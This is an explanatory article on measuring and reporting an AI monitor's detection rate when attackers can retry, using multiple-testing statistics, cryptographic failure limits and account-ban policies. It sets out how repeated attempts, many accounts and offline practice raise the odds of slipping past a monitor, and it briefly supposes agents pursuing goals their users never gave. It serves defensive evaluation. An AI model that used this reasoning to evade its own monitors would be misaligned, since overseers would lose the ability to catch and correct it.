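# How to Measure and Report an AI Monitor's Detection Rate When Attackers Can Try Many Times

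## What a detection rate measures, and what repeated attempts do to it

An AI monitor is a system that reads what an AI model receives or does and flags what looks harmful. Companies that offer large language models to the public use monitors to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Monitors also check AI agents, models that act on a computer through tools, for signs that they are pursuing goals their users never gave them. The usual measure of a monitor is its detection rate, the share of harmful attempts that it flags. To measure this, an evaluator collects a set of harmful attempts, runs the monitor once on each, and reports the percentage flagged, such as 99%.

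A detection rate describes a single attempt. An attacker who can try again needs only one attempt to go unflagged and can discard the rest. Against a monitor with 99% detection, an attacker with 100 independent attempts will more often than not get at least one through. Statisticians have studied the same problem, called multiple testing, since the 1950s, because a researcher who runs enough tests will probably find a "significant" result by luck. Much of their work also applies to monitors.

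### From a score to a flag

Most monitors compute a score, then use it to decide what to flag. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a monitor that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. It is a probe, a small classifier that computes a score between 0 and 1 from the language model's internal activations as the model processes a prompt. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every prompt that scores above it. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses the same approach to monitor agents. The monitor receives the user's task and a record of the agent's tool calls, returns a suspicion score, and sends the record to a human reviewer if the score passes the threshold. Kramár and colleagues also test language models that return a verdict without a score, which leaves the operator no threshold to adjust.

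Three rates describe how well the flags match the truth. The detection rate is the share of harmful attempts that the monitor flags. The miss rate, m, is the chance that a single harmful attempt goes unflagged, which equals one minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The first two count only harmful cases and the third only harmless ones, so none of them depends on how common harm is. Accuracy does depend on it, so if one case in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

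All of these rates depend on the monitor, the threshold and the set of test cases. At one fixed threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 2.4% of harmful prompts altered with publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), 8.6% of short, plainly worded attacks, 26% of conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0.7% on short everyday prompts to 11.5% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues suspect that mislabelled examples explain some of the errors. Even so, an evaluator could truthfully report a detection rate of 98% or 58% for this probe, depending on the test set.

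Measuring the miss rate also requires knowing which cases are harmful. Evaluators know this for attacks they wrote themselves, but nobody labels the live traffic that a monitor lets through. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much its agent monitor misses on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. The false alarm rate is easier to bound. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer monitoring system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Some of those flags may have been correct, but if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate can be at most slightly higher than the flag rate.

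### Attempts as hypothesis tests

A hypothesis test rejects a default claim, the null hypothesis, only when the evidence against it is strong enough. For a monitor, the null hypothesis can be "this attempt is harmful". Letting the attempt pass then means rejecting the null, and flagging it means keeping the null. A miss is a false rejection, or type I error, and its probability m corresponds to the significance level, usually written α. A false alarm is a type II error, in which the monitor keeps a null that is false.

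There is official precedent for assuming harm until shown otherwise. In the appendices to the MARSSIM survey manual, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) describes two ways to set up a survey of a site that may be radioactively contaminated. In Scenario A, the null hypothesis is that the site exceeds the limit for release, so releasing a contaminated site is a type I error. In Scenario B, the null hypothesis is that the site meets the limit, so the same wrongful release is a type II error. In a survey, this choice determines what happens to the site when the measurements are inconclusive, but for a monitor with a fixed threshold, it only changes which error is called type I and which is called type II.

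Much of the monitoring literature uses the opposite labels. *Back to Basics* caps the share of harmless records that the monitor may escalate at α, then looks for the monitor that catches the largest share of harmful records within that cap. A miss is then a type II error. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, point out that the labels are arbitrary and use "type I" for whichever error the user most wants to limit. In their cancer example, that error is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. The choice of labels doesn't change the arithmetic below.

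When an attacker makes n harmful attempts, the monitor runs n tests. The null hypothesis in each test is that the attempt is harmful, so every null hypothesis is true, and a false rejection is an attempt that goes unflagged. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false rejection the family-wise error rate. If an unflagged harmful attempt counts as a success for the attacker, this rate as a function of n is the success curve S(n).

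The FDA, the US drug regulator, explains the effect with the weather. If the chance of rain is 10% today and 10% tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one of those days is close to 20%. The agency is concerned about drug trials that measure several outcomes and count the drug as effective if any one of them improves. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, quotes the agency's calculation that two independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, give a useless drug about a 10% chance of passing. With twenty such outcomes, the chance would be 64%. Similarly, an attacker with twenty prompts needs only one to get past the monitor.

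Researchers who run thousands of tests at once often find the family-wise error rate too strict. Li and Tong (2020) note in *Statistical hypothesis testing versus machine-learning binary classification* that fields such as genomics mostly control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. Switching to that rate doesn't help here, because every attempt in an attacker's series is harmful, so every pass is a false rejection and the two rates are equal. Computing the false discovery rate over all traffic would be worse, because it would look reassuringly low just because harmful cases are rare. If one case in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 1% of those, only about one in a million of the cases it passes is harmful, but that case could still be the one the attacker was after.

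The parallel with hypothesis testing is limited because a monitor does binary classification, which Li and Tong distinguish from testing. A test pools many observations into one decision about a population, and the truth about that population stays unknown, while a classifier decides each case separately, using a rule learned from cases with known labels. For a monitor, the important difference is where the error rate comes from. A statistician who chooses α = 5% gets an error rate of 5% if the test's assumptions hold, because theory gives the distribution of the test result under the null. No theory gives the distribution of a monitor's scores over harmful attempts, so the evaluator has to measure m on examples, and the attacker can send attempts unlike them.

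### The success curve for independent attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same miss rate m and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the outcome of another. The monitor flags a given attempt with probability 1 − m. It flags all n with probability (1 − m) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one gets through is

S(n) = 1 − (1 − m)^n.

With 99% detection, m is 0.01 and S is 9.6% at 10 attempts, 50% at 69 and 63% at 100. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated requests to a language model, where a 1% chance of success on one try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 tries, although no single try has become more effective.

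When n × m is small, S(n) is close to n × m, so ten attempts at a 1% miss rate give an attacker almost a 10% chance of success. An attacker with 1/m attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, however small m is. Even odds take roughly 0.69/m attempts, so halving the miss rate doubles that number. Miss rates are therefore better to compare than detection rates, which can look alike but differ a good deal in practice. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.5% increases the attempts needed for even odds from 69 to about 138, while raising it from 90% to 90.5% hardly changes the number.

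Both assumptions are useful for drawing a first curve, but they will have to be dropped. Miss rates differ because some harmful goals are easier to get past a monitor than others. Attempts are also not independent in general. An attacker who resubmits identical text to a monitor that always gives it the same score gains nothing from the second try, so S(n) stays at m. An attacker who learns from each flag may do much better than the formula predicts. Nguyen and colleagues give the same warning about their own example, which may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty.

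### Working back from a tolerable risk

Statisticians usually run this calculation in reverse. They choose an acceptable family-wise error rate and work out how strict each test must be. The two standard methods are the Bonferroni and Šidák corrections.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests, so for 5% over 100 tests, each test gets a level of 0.05%. It works because the chance of at least one error can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent. Li and Tong describe it as conservative but guaranteed. For a monitor, the guarantee allows for any dependence between attempts, but only if m is still the right miss rate for later attempts. An attacker who has learned from the first 49 attempts may have changed the miss rate for the fiftieth.

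The Šidák correction assumes independence and solves the formula for S(n) exactly. To hold S(n) to a chosen value s, the miss rate must be

m = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n).

With s = 5% and n = 100, the miss rate m is 0.0513%, or a detection rate of 99.95% per attempt. The Bonferroni correction gives 0.05%, which is nearly the same, as it always is when the acceptable risk is small. A monitor that catches 99% of single attempts has a miss rate about twenty times too high to limit an attacker with 100 attempts to a 5% chance of success. For 1,000 attempts, the required detection rate rises to about 99.995%.

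A statistician can correct for multiple tests by using a smaller α, but this reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A monitor's operator can similarly lower the threshold, so that more harmful attempts score above it, but more harmless cases will too.

### The price in false alarms

A simple model shows how steep the price is. Let the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the scores of harmful attempts follow one with the same spread and mean 4. The two distributions then stand four standard deviations apart, which is a generous separation; Tong and colleagues use two in a simulation of their own. For a threshold t, the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless distribution above t, and the miss rate is the share of the harmful distribution below it. The curve that detection and false alarms trace as t moves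 is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Four points on it, with the success curve for independent attempts added:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | S(10) | S(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 81.9% | 86.5% | over 99.9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 95.3% | 38.3% | 99.2% |
| 1.67 | 4.7% | 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.72 | 24% | 99.95% | 0.5% | 5% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor detects about 95% of attempts, so an attacker with 100 tries is almost certain to get at least one through. Raising the detection rate to the 99.95% given by the Šidák calculation would mean flagging about 24% of harmless requests. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, false alarms would rise from 10,000 to 240,000 a day.

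The exact percentages assume that scores are normally distributed, and real scores are unlikely to follow that distribution in the far tails. A miss rate of 0.05% depends on the lowest-scoring one in 2,000 harmful attempts, where an evaluator has the least data and which an attacker would most like to produce. If that tail is thicker than a normal curve's, the table understates what it takes to reach a miss rate that low.

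A threshold chosen from a sample can miss its target error rate on new cases. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold that kept the prioritised error within 5% in the sample. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error below 5%, as one would expect, since a rate estimated from a sample is too low about as often as it is too high. They instead pick a somewhat stricter threshold, strict enough that the true error has only a small, stated probability of exceeding the limit. An operator who tunes a monitor to exactly 99.95% detection on a test set has no such safety margin.

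Operators tend to fix the false alarm rate and accept the miss rate that results. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one of their classifiers so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, because real attacks are very rare and benign users should almost never trigger the monitor. Both choices are reasonable for a product that many people use harmlessly. But the weighting counts each miss as one error among many, even though an attacker who can keep trying needs only one miss to succeed.

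A high false alarm rate is easier to tolerate when a flag doesn't automatically lead to a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues also built a two-stage system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one that uses more. Since the first stage only escalates, they could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal tests. This saves compute and reduces wrongful refusals, but there is still a trade-off between detection and false alarms. The system stops a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it, so it misses at least as many as the weaker stage would alone. If the first stage detects 99.95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the whole system detects about 95%.

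The other option is a monitor that better separates harmful from harmless traffic. In the normal model, detecting 99.95% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate requires the two score distributions to be 5.6 standard deviations apart instead of four. Against an attacker with 1,000 attempts, they must be 6.2 apart. The required separation grows slowly with the number of attempts, whereas a monitor that stays at four standard deviations would have to flag 45% of harmless traffic to limit the same attacker to a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

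## Deciding what counts as an attempt and what a failed one costs

An evaluator has to decide what n counts before using the success curve. The formula works only if the miss rate and the attempt budget use the same unit, and a single test can yield very different miss rates depending on the unit.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 harmful conversations of ten requests each, and the monitor flags 950 of the 1,000 requests, for a miss rate of 5% per request. If the 50 misses are all the requests in five conversations, the miss rate per conversation is also 5%. If they are spread across 50 conversations, every conversation contains a flag, so the miss rate per conversation is zero. But if a flag blocks only one answer and lets the conversation continue, an attacker who wanted just one answer would still have got it in half of the conversations.

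### Choosing a unit

One attempt should be the smallest try that can give the attacker what they want, and the evaluator should state what counts as flagging it.

| Unit | Threat it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One answer is enough to do harm | Ignores harm built up over several answers |
| Conversation | The attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns | A flag on the last turn may come too late |
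| Agent run | An agent takes many actions towards one harmful outcome | Runs vary greatly in length |
| Account | The operator bans accounts after flags | One attacker can hold many accounts |
| Hour | People search for a weakness by hand | Depends on skill and on automation |
| Dollar | Attackers can buy accounts, computing power or labour | Prices change |

Queries, conversations and agent runs are attempts, while accounts, hours and dollars measure the resources an attacker uses to make them. Converting between attempts and resources requires knowing how fast attackers work. Someone typing by hand might send 30 queries an hour, and a script could send as many in seconds, so hours are a better measure for human attackers than for automated ones.

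*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures effort in time. It sketches how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse low. The developer pays a red team to get past the safeguards with a set of harmful requests, then plots how many requests each member gets fulfilled against the time they spent. The paper uses "attempt" to mean a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If that novice sent 50 harmful queries a day, a monitor that missed 0.1% of queries would have about even odds of missing at least one within two weeks. Treating the 0.1% as the miss rate per attempt would therefore understate the chance of a miss by a factor of about 500.

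### Many runs and no attacker

A small miss rate can also matter when nobody is searching for a miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run out of a million, and its monitor misses 1% of harmful runs. A billion runs would include about 1,000 harmful ones, and the monitor would miss about ten of them.

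The natural unit here is the agent run, and n is the number of harmful runs across the whole deployment, regardless of who started them. S(n), the chance of at least one miss in n harmful runs, is hardly worth reporting because it is already over 99.99% at 1,000 runs. The expected number of misses, n × m, is more useful, along with an estimate of how much damage one miss could do.

Banning users does little about this kind of failure, but the operator can withdraw or repair the model after a flag. Because all copies share the same weights, this may protect every later run. It can't undo the runs that finished while the flag was waiting for review, so if reviewers take a week to act, an evaluator should count the harmful runs from that week.

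### What the defender sees

For deliberate attackers, n depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Sometimes the defender never sees the failure. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) studied attackers looking for images that a classifier would label wrongly. Their defence keeps a history of each user's queries and looks for suspiciously similar ones, a sign that someone is refining an attack. They acknowledge that it can't detect an attacker who prepares entirely offline and submits only the result.

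Offline failures don't count toward any limit the operator sets, so they don't belong in n. They do affect m, because an attempt that has already worked on another system may be much more likely to get past the monitor than a typical test case. If red-teamers can practise offline, the evaluator should measure the miss rate on what they finally submit, since an average over everything they tried would be too low.

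An attacker may also see that an attempt has failed but lose almost nothing. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an automated check may delay or withhold a response, and that a notice of a check doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. This is considerate towards biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate work will trigger some of these checks. But if nothing else follows, an attacker loses only a little time and can make as many attempts as they have patience for.

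More often, failures accumulate until they trigger a penalty. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on attacks against classifiers, objects that researchers often count flagged and unflagged queries equally. In many security systems, a flagged query can lead to rate limits, blocking or human intervention. Other researchers have redesigned attacks to produce only a few hundred flagged queries, but the paper argues that even a few hundred are plenty to alert a defender.

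OpenAI's penalties come in stages. According to *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. In a high-confidence case, OpenAI blocks the individual user. For its cybersecurity models, according to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI temporarily suspends access once suspicious activity passes set thresholds. Before it cuts off a single user, it sends warnings and has a person review the case.

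Under rules like these, the number of attempts depends on how fast the attacker works. Someone who sent 20 harmful requests a day through a seven-day grace period would make 140 attempts. With a 1% miss rate, they would have a 76% chance of at least one success.

### If the first flag ends the attack

If the first flag ends the attack, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which has probability m however many attempts they had planned. A defender could therefore object that the success curve is irrelevant to a well-run service, and that the single-attempt detection rate is the right number to report.

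Some systems work like this. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, closes a connection after any record fails an authentication check, according to the RFC Editor's *Using TLS to Secure QUIC*. A company that monitors its own AI agents could come close by shutting an agent down at the first confirmed flag and investigating every copy. The argument is sound wherever a flag prevents further attempts, but m must be the miss rate of the attempt the attacker submits after any offline practice.

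Public services rarely treat one flag as final, because it may be a false alarm. Chen and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1% of harmless queries. At that rate, a person who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A service that banned accounts at the first flag would lose most of its heavy users. If it waited for five flags, the chance of banning this person would fall to about 0.4%, assuming that false alarms are independent. They often aren't, because someone who works in security, for example, will keep sending the kind of request that triggers them.

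Wrongful bans happen under existing rules too. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000, or about 11%, succeeded. For the previous half-year, Anthropic (2026) listed 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals, of which about 3% succeeded. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so the figures don't measure any one monitor's false alarm rate.

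Suppose, then, that the operator ends an attacker's access at flag number f. Until the attacker succeeds, every attempt produces a flag, so the formula for independent attempts applies with f in place of n:

S = 1 − (1 − m)^f.

At a 1% miss rate, an attacker allowed one flag has a 1% chance of success, and an attacker allowed five has a 4.9% chance. The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. For an attacker with one account and a small number of allowed flags, f, the single-attempt miss rate understates the chance of success by a factor of about f, which an evaluator can easily correct.

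### Limits on accounts

An attacker with several accounts gets the full allowance of flags on each one. If the allowance is five flags and the attacker has 20 accounts that the operator can't link, the total is 100 flags. At a 1% miss rate, that raises the attacker's chance of success from 4.9% with one account to 63%. If the operator banned each account at its first flag, the attacker would still have an 18% chance across the 20 accounts. For a threat that requires two unflagged answers instead of one, the chance with 100 flags is 27%.

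Researchers have known about this weakness of account-based defences for years. Chen and colleagues assumed that attackers could open any number of accounts at some cost each, so they measured their defence by how many accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also notes that attackers with multiple accounts can bypass account-level defences.

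Well-organised groups can obtain far more than 20 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI companies to train their own models on Claude's answers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, or fewer than 700 exchanges per account. AI News adds that a single network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and quotes Anthropic as saying that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place." The case shows how many accounts a determined group can get, but it gives no miss rate for a harmful request because the companies wanted large numbers of ordinary answers. An attacker with 20,000 unlinked accounts, each banned at its first flag, would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once against a monitor that detects 99.99% of attempts.

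Accounts on some platforms are cheap. The University of Cambridge tracks the price of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. Min (2025) reports prices as low as 8 cents for social media accounts, and The Jerusalem Post reports that phone numbers for verification typically cost under 30 cents. At 30 cents each, 20 accounts would cost $6. But a verified account can still be blocked, and a company can make each account much more expensive by asking for a payment card or an identity document. At $1,500 each, 20 accounts would cost $30,000, more than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' argument can afford.

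Linking accounts helps even if it often fails. Let s be the chance that an attacker succeeds on one account before losing it, and r the chance that they manage to return after a ban. The overall chance is then

S = s / (1 − r(1 − s)).

If s is 4.9%, an attacker who can return after 90% of bans eventually succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 9% for one who can return after only half of them. An operator could therefore gain as much from better identity checks as from a substantially better monitor, but an evaluation that tests only the monitor would not measure that gain.

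Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure both. During their main evaluation, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers, because bans would reduce the time spent looking for weaknesses and make the results more volatile. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score for each one. A separate red team tries to get around the identity checks to establish how large the penalty should be. Experts can estimate the penalty for methods that would be illegal to test. If someone needed 40 hours and 12 simulated bans to succeed, and replacing an account takes ten hours, the evaluator would record 160 hours.

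### When an attempt is worth making

Penalties may also stop people from trying at all. Let G be what the attacker gains from a success and P what they lose from a flag, both in dollars. Ignoring the cost of making the attempt, it pays on average only if

m × G > (1 − m) × P.

At a 1% miss rate, an attempt is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 99 times the penalty. An attacker who loses a 30-cent account when flagged needs a gain of more than about $30, while one who loses a $1,500 account needs more than $148,500. If only one flag in ten leads to a penalty, the effective penalty is a tenth as large.

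In this simple model, the tenth attempt is worth as much to the attacker as the first. A calculating attacker therefore either never starts or keeps trying until they succeed or can't continue. Deterrence reduces the number of attackers but leaves S unchanged for those who do attack, so an evaluator should report deterrence and S separately. In a similar approach, Clymer and colleagues estimate how much time causing harm would take with the safeguards in place, then combine this with a survey-based estimate of how much time novices would be willing to spend.

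Estimates of deterrence are much less certain than estimates of miss rates. Attackers may not know m, may not care about money, or may live where no investigation can reach them. Someone who wants to kill many people might accept almost any penalty. The condition is most informative about ordinary crime, where gains have a market value.

### A rule from cryptography

Cryptographers have a standard rule for choosing an error rate based on how many failures they allow. A message authentication code is a tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key can only guess. A T-bit tag has 2^T possible values, so each guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2^T. This probability is equivalent to a monitor's miss rate.

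Dworkin (2005), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST also known as SP 800-38B, advises systems to limit the number of failed verifications for each key. The tag length should satisfy

T ≥ log₂(MaxInvalids / Risk).

MaxInvalids is the number of failures allowed before users retire the key, and Risk is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a forged message. The rule amounts to a Bonferroni correction, because the total chance of a successful guess is about MaxInvalids × 2^−T for a T-bit tag, and the tag must be long enough to keep this at or below Risk. In Dworkin's example, users retire the key after 1,024 (2^10) failures and tolerate a risk of about one in a million (2^−20). Dividing 2^10 by 2^−20 gives 2^30, so the tag needs at least 30 bits.

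By the same rule, a monitor's m must not exceed the acceptable risk divided by the number of flags allowed. A 30-bit tag has a miss rate of about one in a billion. A monitor with 99% detection is only as strong as a tag of less than seven bits. Dworkin considers 64 bits sufficient for most applications and requires a careful risk analysis for anything shorter. NIST (2025) has since decided to revise Dworkin's publication and proposed a minimum of 32 bits, while still recommending at least 64 in general.

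The rule also specifies which failures to count together. Dworkin's limit covers failures across all implementations that use a key, no matter who causes them. QUIC, a newer internet protocol, ignores packets that fail authentication instead of closing the connection as TLS does. Its specification, published by the RFC Editor, therefore requires each endpoint to count failures across all the keys used in a connection and to close the connection when the total passes a fixed limit. An operator who counts flags separately for each account lets an attacker reset the count by opening a new account.

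A tag's miss rate is more certain than a monitor's because it follows from how users choose the key. Dworkin requires the key to be secret and random, so as long as the cipher is sound, a clever attacker can't guess any better than another. A monitor's miss rate is estimated from examples and can vary widely with the kind of attack, as it did for Kramár and colleagues' probe. Retiring a key also makes anything an attacker has learned about it useless, whereas banning an account doesn't change the monitor, and even a retrained monitor may have many of the same weaknesses.

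Limits for tags also depend on assumptions. *GCM-SST* (2024), a draft specification for another authentication method, reports that attackers can almost always find out whether a forgery worked, contrary to what NIST had assumed when it allowed short tags for GCM, a widely used method. NIST now plans to drop GCM tags shorter than 96 bits. Longer tags are practical because each extra bit to send or store halves the chance of a correct guess. For a monitor, though, halving the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise the false alarm rate from 4.7% to 7.7% in the normal model of scores used earlier.

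## Estimating the chance of a miss within n attempts

Suppose two monitors each detect 99% of harmful attempts in a test with 100 scenarios. Each scenario is one harmful goal in one setting, which an attacker can attempt many times. Monitor A misses 1% of the attempts in every scenario. Monitor B catches every attempt in 99 scenarios and misses every attempt in the remaining one. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at one of these goals has a 63% chance of getting at least one past monitor A. Against monitor B, the chance averages 1% across the 100 scenarios, because the attacker succeeds on the first attempt in one scenario and never succeeds in the other 99.

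The formula 1 − (1 − m)^n gives 63% for both monitors because it uses only the average miss rate. For monitor B, the evaluator has to calculate a success curve for each scenario and then average the curves. The order matters because S(n) can't rise above 100%. Once an attacker is almost sure to succeed in a scenario, a higher miss rate there adds almost nothing to S(n), though it still raises the average m. If attempts within each scenario are independent, applying the formula to the average miss rate can overstate the average S(n) but never understate it.

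An evaluator who makes one attempt per scenario can't tell the two monitors apart, since each would miss about one attempt in 100. Only repeated attempts on the same scenario reveal the difference. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly reports that language models without a monitor can have comparable benchmark scores but differ by an order of magnitude in the number of failures to expect in deployment.

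Real data can be closer to monitor B than to monitor A. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had a model write many programs for each of 164 problems and measured how often at least one of k programs passed the tests. Their largest model succeeded on 28.8% of first tries. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 97% of them. The model solved 47% with ten tries and 72% with 100, because it almost always solved some problems and almost never solved others.

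Spread can also change which of two monitors is better. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with two sets of three problems. If we read its numbers as miss rates, one monitor has rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other has rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. The averages are 53% and 13%, so the second monitor looks far better on single attempts, but it is worse from 11 attempts on. At 100 attempts, the second monitor's S is over 99%, while the first's is 70% because it still protects one of the three scenarios fairly well.

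### An unbiased estimate from repeated attempts

For each scenario, let G be the number of attempts the evaluator made and H the number that the monitor missed. For any n up to G, the estimate of S(n) in that scenario is

1 − C(G − H, n) / C(G, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all the sets of n attempts that the evaluator could pick from the G on record, and the numerator counts the sets that contain no miss. The fraction is therefore the chance that n attempts picked at random were all flagged. Averaging the estimates over the scenarios gives the estimate for the whole test.

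Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced this estimator for their programming tests and proved that it is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. This is because, if the G attempts are independent and share a miss rate m, any n of them are all flagged with probability (1 − m)^n. The estimator averages over every choice of n attempts, which reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

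Consider a test with 50 scenarios and 100 attempts in each. The monitor misses no attempts in 40 scenarios, two in each of eight others, and 17 in each of the last two. That makes 50 misses in 5,000 attempts, or a detection rate of 99%.

| Scenarios | Misses per 100 attempts | S(10) | S(100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 2 | 19.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 17 | 85.9% | 100% |
| Average of all 50 | 1 | 6.5% | 20% |
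| Independence formula, m = 1% | 1 | 9.6% | 63% |

The 19.1% is easy to check by hand. When the evaluator picks ten of the 100 attempts, the chance of leaving out one particular miss is 90/100, and the chance of then leaving out the other is 89/99. Their product is 80.9%, so the chance of including at least one miss is 19.1%. Code for larger cases should also multiply one fraction at a time, because C(a, b) quickly becomes too large to handle accurately.

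When n equals G, as in the S(100) column, the estimate only reflects whether a scenario had any miss at all. The eight scenarios with two misses get 100%, but an attacker could still fail there. With a true miss rate of 2%, another 100 attempts would all fail 13% of the time. Some of the 40 scenarios with no misses presumably have a small miss rate that the test didn't reveal, and on average the two errors cancel. But the estimate is noisy, so G should be well above the largest n of interest. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100. Estimating S(n) for n above G requires fitting a curve, which adds further assumptions.

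Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that skipping the combinatorics and putting each scenario's measured miss rate, H/G, into 1 − (1 − m)^n gives estimates that are consistently too low. They also show that the gap doesn't fully close even when G is more than five times n. If a scenario's true miss rate is 1%, for example, S(100) is 63%. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts and uses this shortcut would get 47% on average. Over a third of such tests would have no misses, and the shortcut would then give zero.

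The shortcut errs in the opposite direction when the evaluator pools the scenarios first. Applying the unbiased estimator to all 5,000 attempts at once, with G = 5,000 and H = 50, gives about 64% for S(100), close to the independence formula's result. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns about a related mistake in tests of code generation, where people apply the estimator to the test cases of a single program instead of to independent samples for one prompt, and the formula still returns a plausible number.

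### Near-duplicates and the effective number of attempts

A deterministic monitor that reads only the prompt gives the same result each time it gets the same prompt, so sending that prompt 100 times counts as one attempt. Repeating a prompt can matter if the monitor reads the answers, because a language model usually samples its answers at random and the text would differ each time.

Counting copies of the same prompt as separate attempts distorts the estimate. Suppose an evaluator sends ten different prompts ten times each, and one prompt gets through every time while the other nine are always caught. With G = 100 and H = 10, the estimate of S(5) is 42%, but an attacker who sent five of the ten prompts, chosen at random, would succeed 50% of the time. The evaluator should merge the copies before counting, which gives G = 10 and H = 1.

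Slightly reworded prompts are harder to deal with because the monitor's answers to them are similar but not identical. Geneticists have the same difficulty when they test hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for links to a disease, because people inherit neighbouring markers together and so the tests overlap. Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues (2008), in *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, propose counting one marker for each block of strongly linked markers, plus every marker outside the blocks. An evaluator could similarly count each family of near-identical prompts as one attempt. If 100 prompts consist of ten families whose members always share a result, then at a 1% miss rate S(100) is 9.6% instead of 63%.

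Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled*, give a general definition of the effective number of independent tests. It is the number of independent tests that would produce the same family-wise error rate. In the notation used here,

effective n = log(1 − S(n)) / log(1 − m).

When an attacker makes 100 attempts, the effective number of attempts is 100 for monitor A and one for monitor B. In the test with 50 scenarios, the effective number is 6.7 for ten attempts and 22 for 100. It can be lower than the actual number even when no attempt is a copy of another. Attempts on the same scenario share its miss rate, so a flag makes it more likely that the attacker has picked a scenario with a low miss rate and will be flagged again. Near-duplicate prompts and differences in miss rate between scenarios both lower the effective number, which measures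 their combined effect.

The effective number is useful for describing a finished test but unreliable for predicting the results of a future one. Geneticists usually estimate it from the correlations between markers, before looking at any test results, and then use it to set a threshold. Halle and colleagues compared five such methods and found that in general they don't control the family-wise error rate. One reason is that the effective number depends on the error rates, so no single value fits every threshold. Estimating it from the wording of prompts would be less reliable still, because prompts that a text-comparison tool rates as similar can get different scores, and prompts it rates as unrelated can exploit the same weakness.

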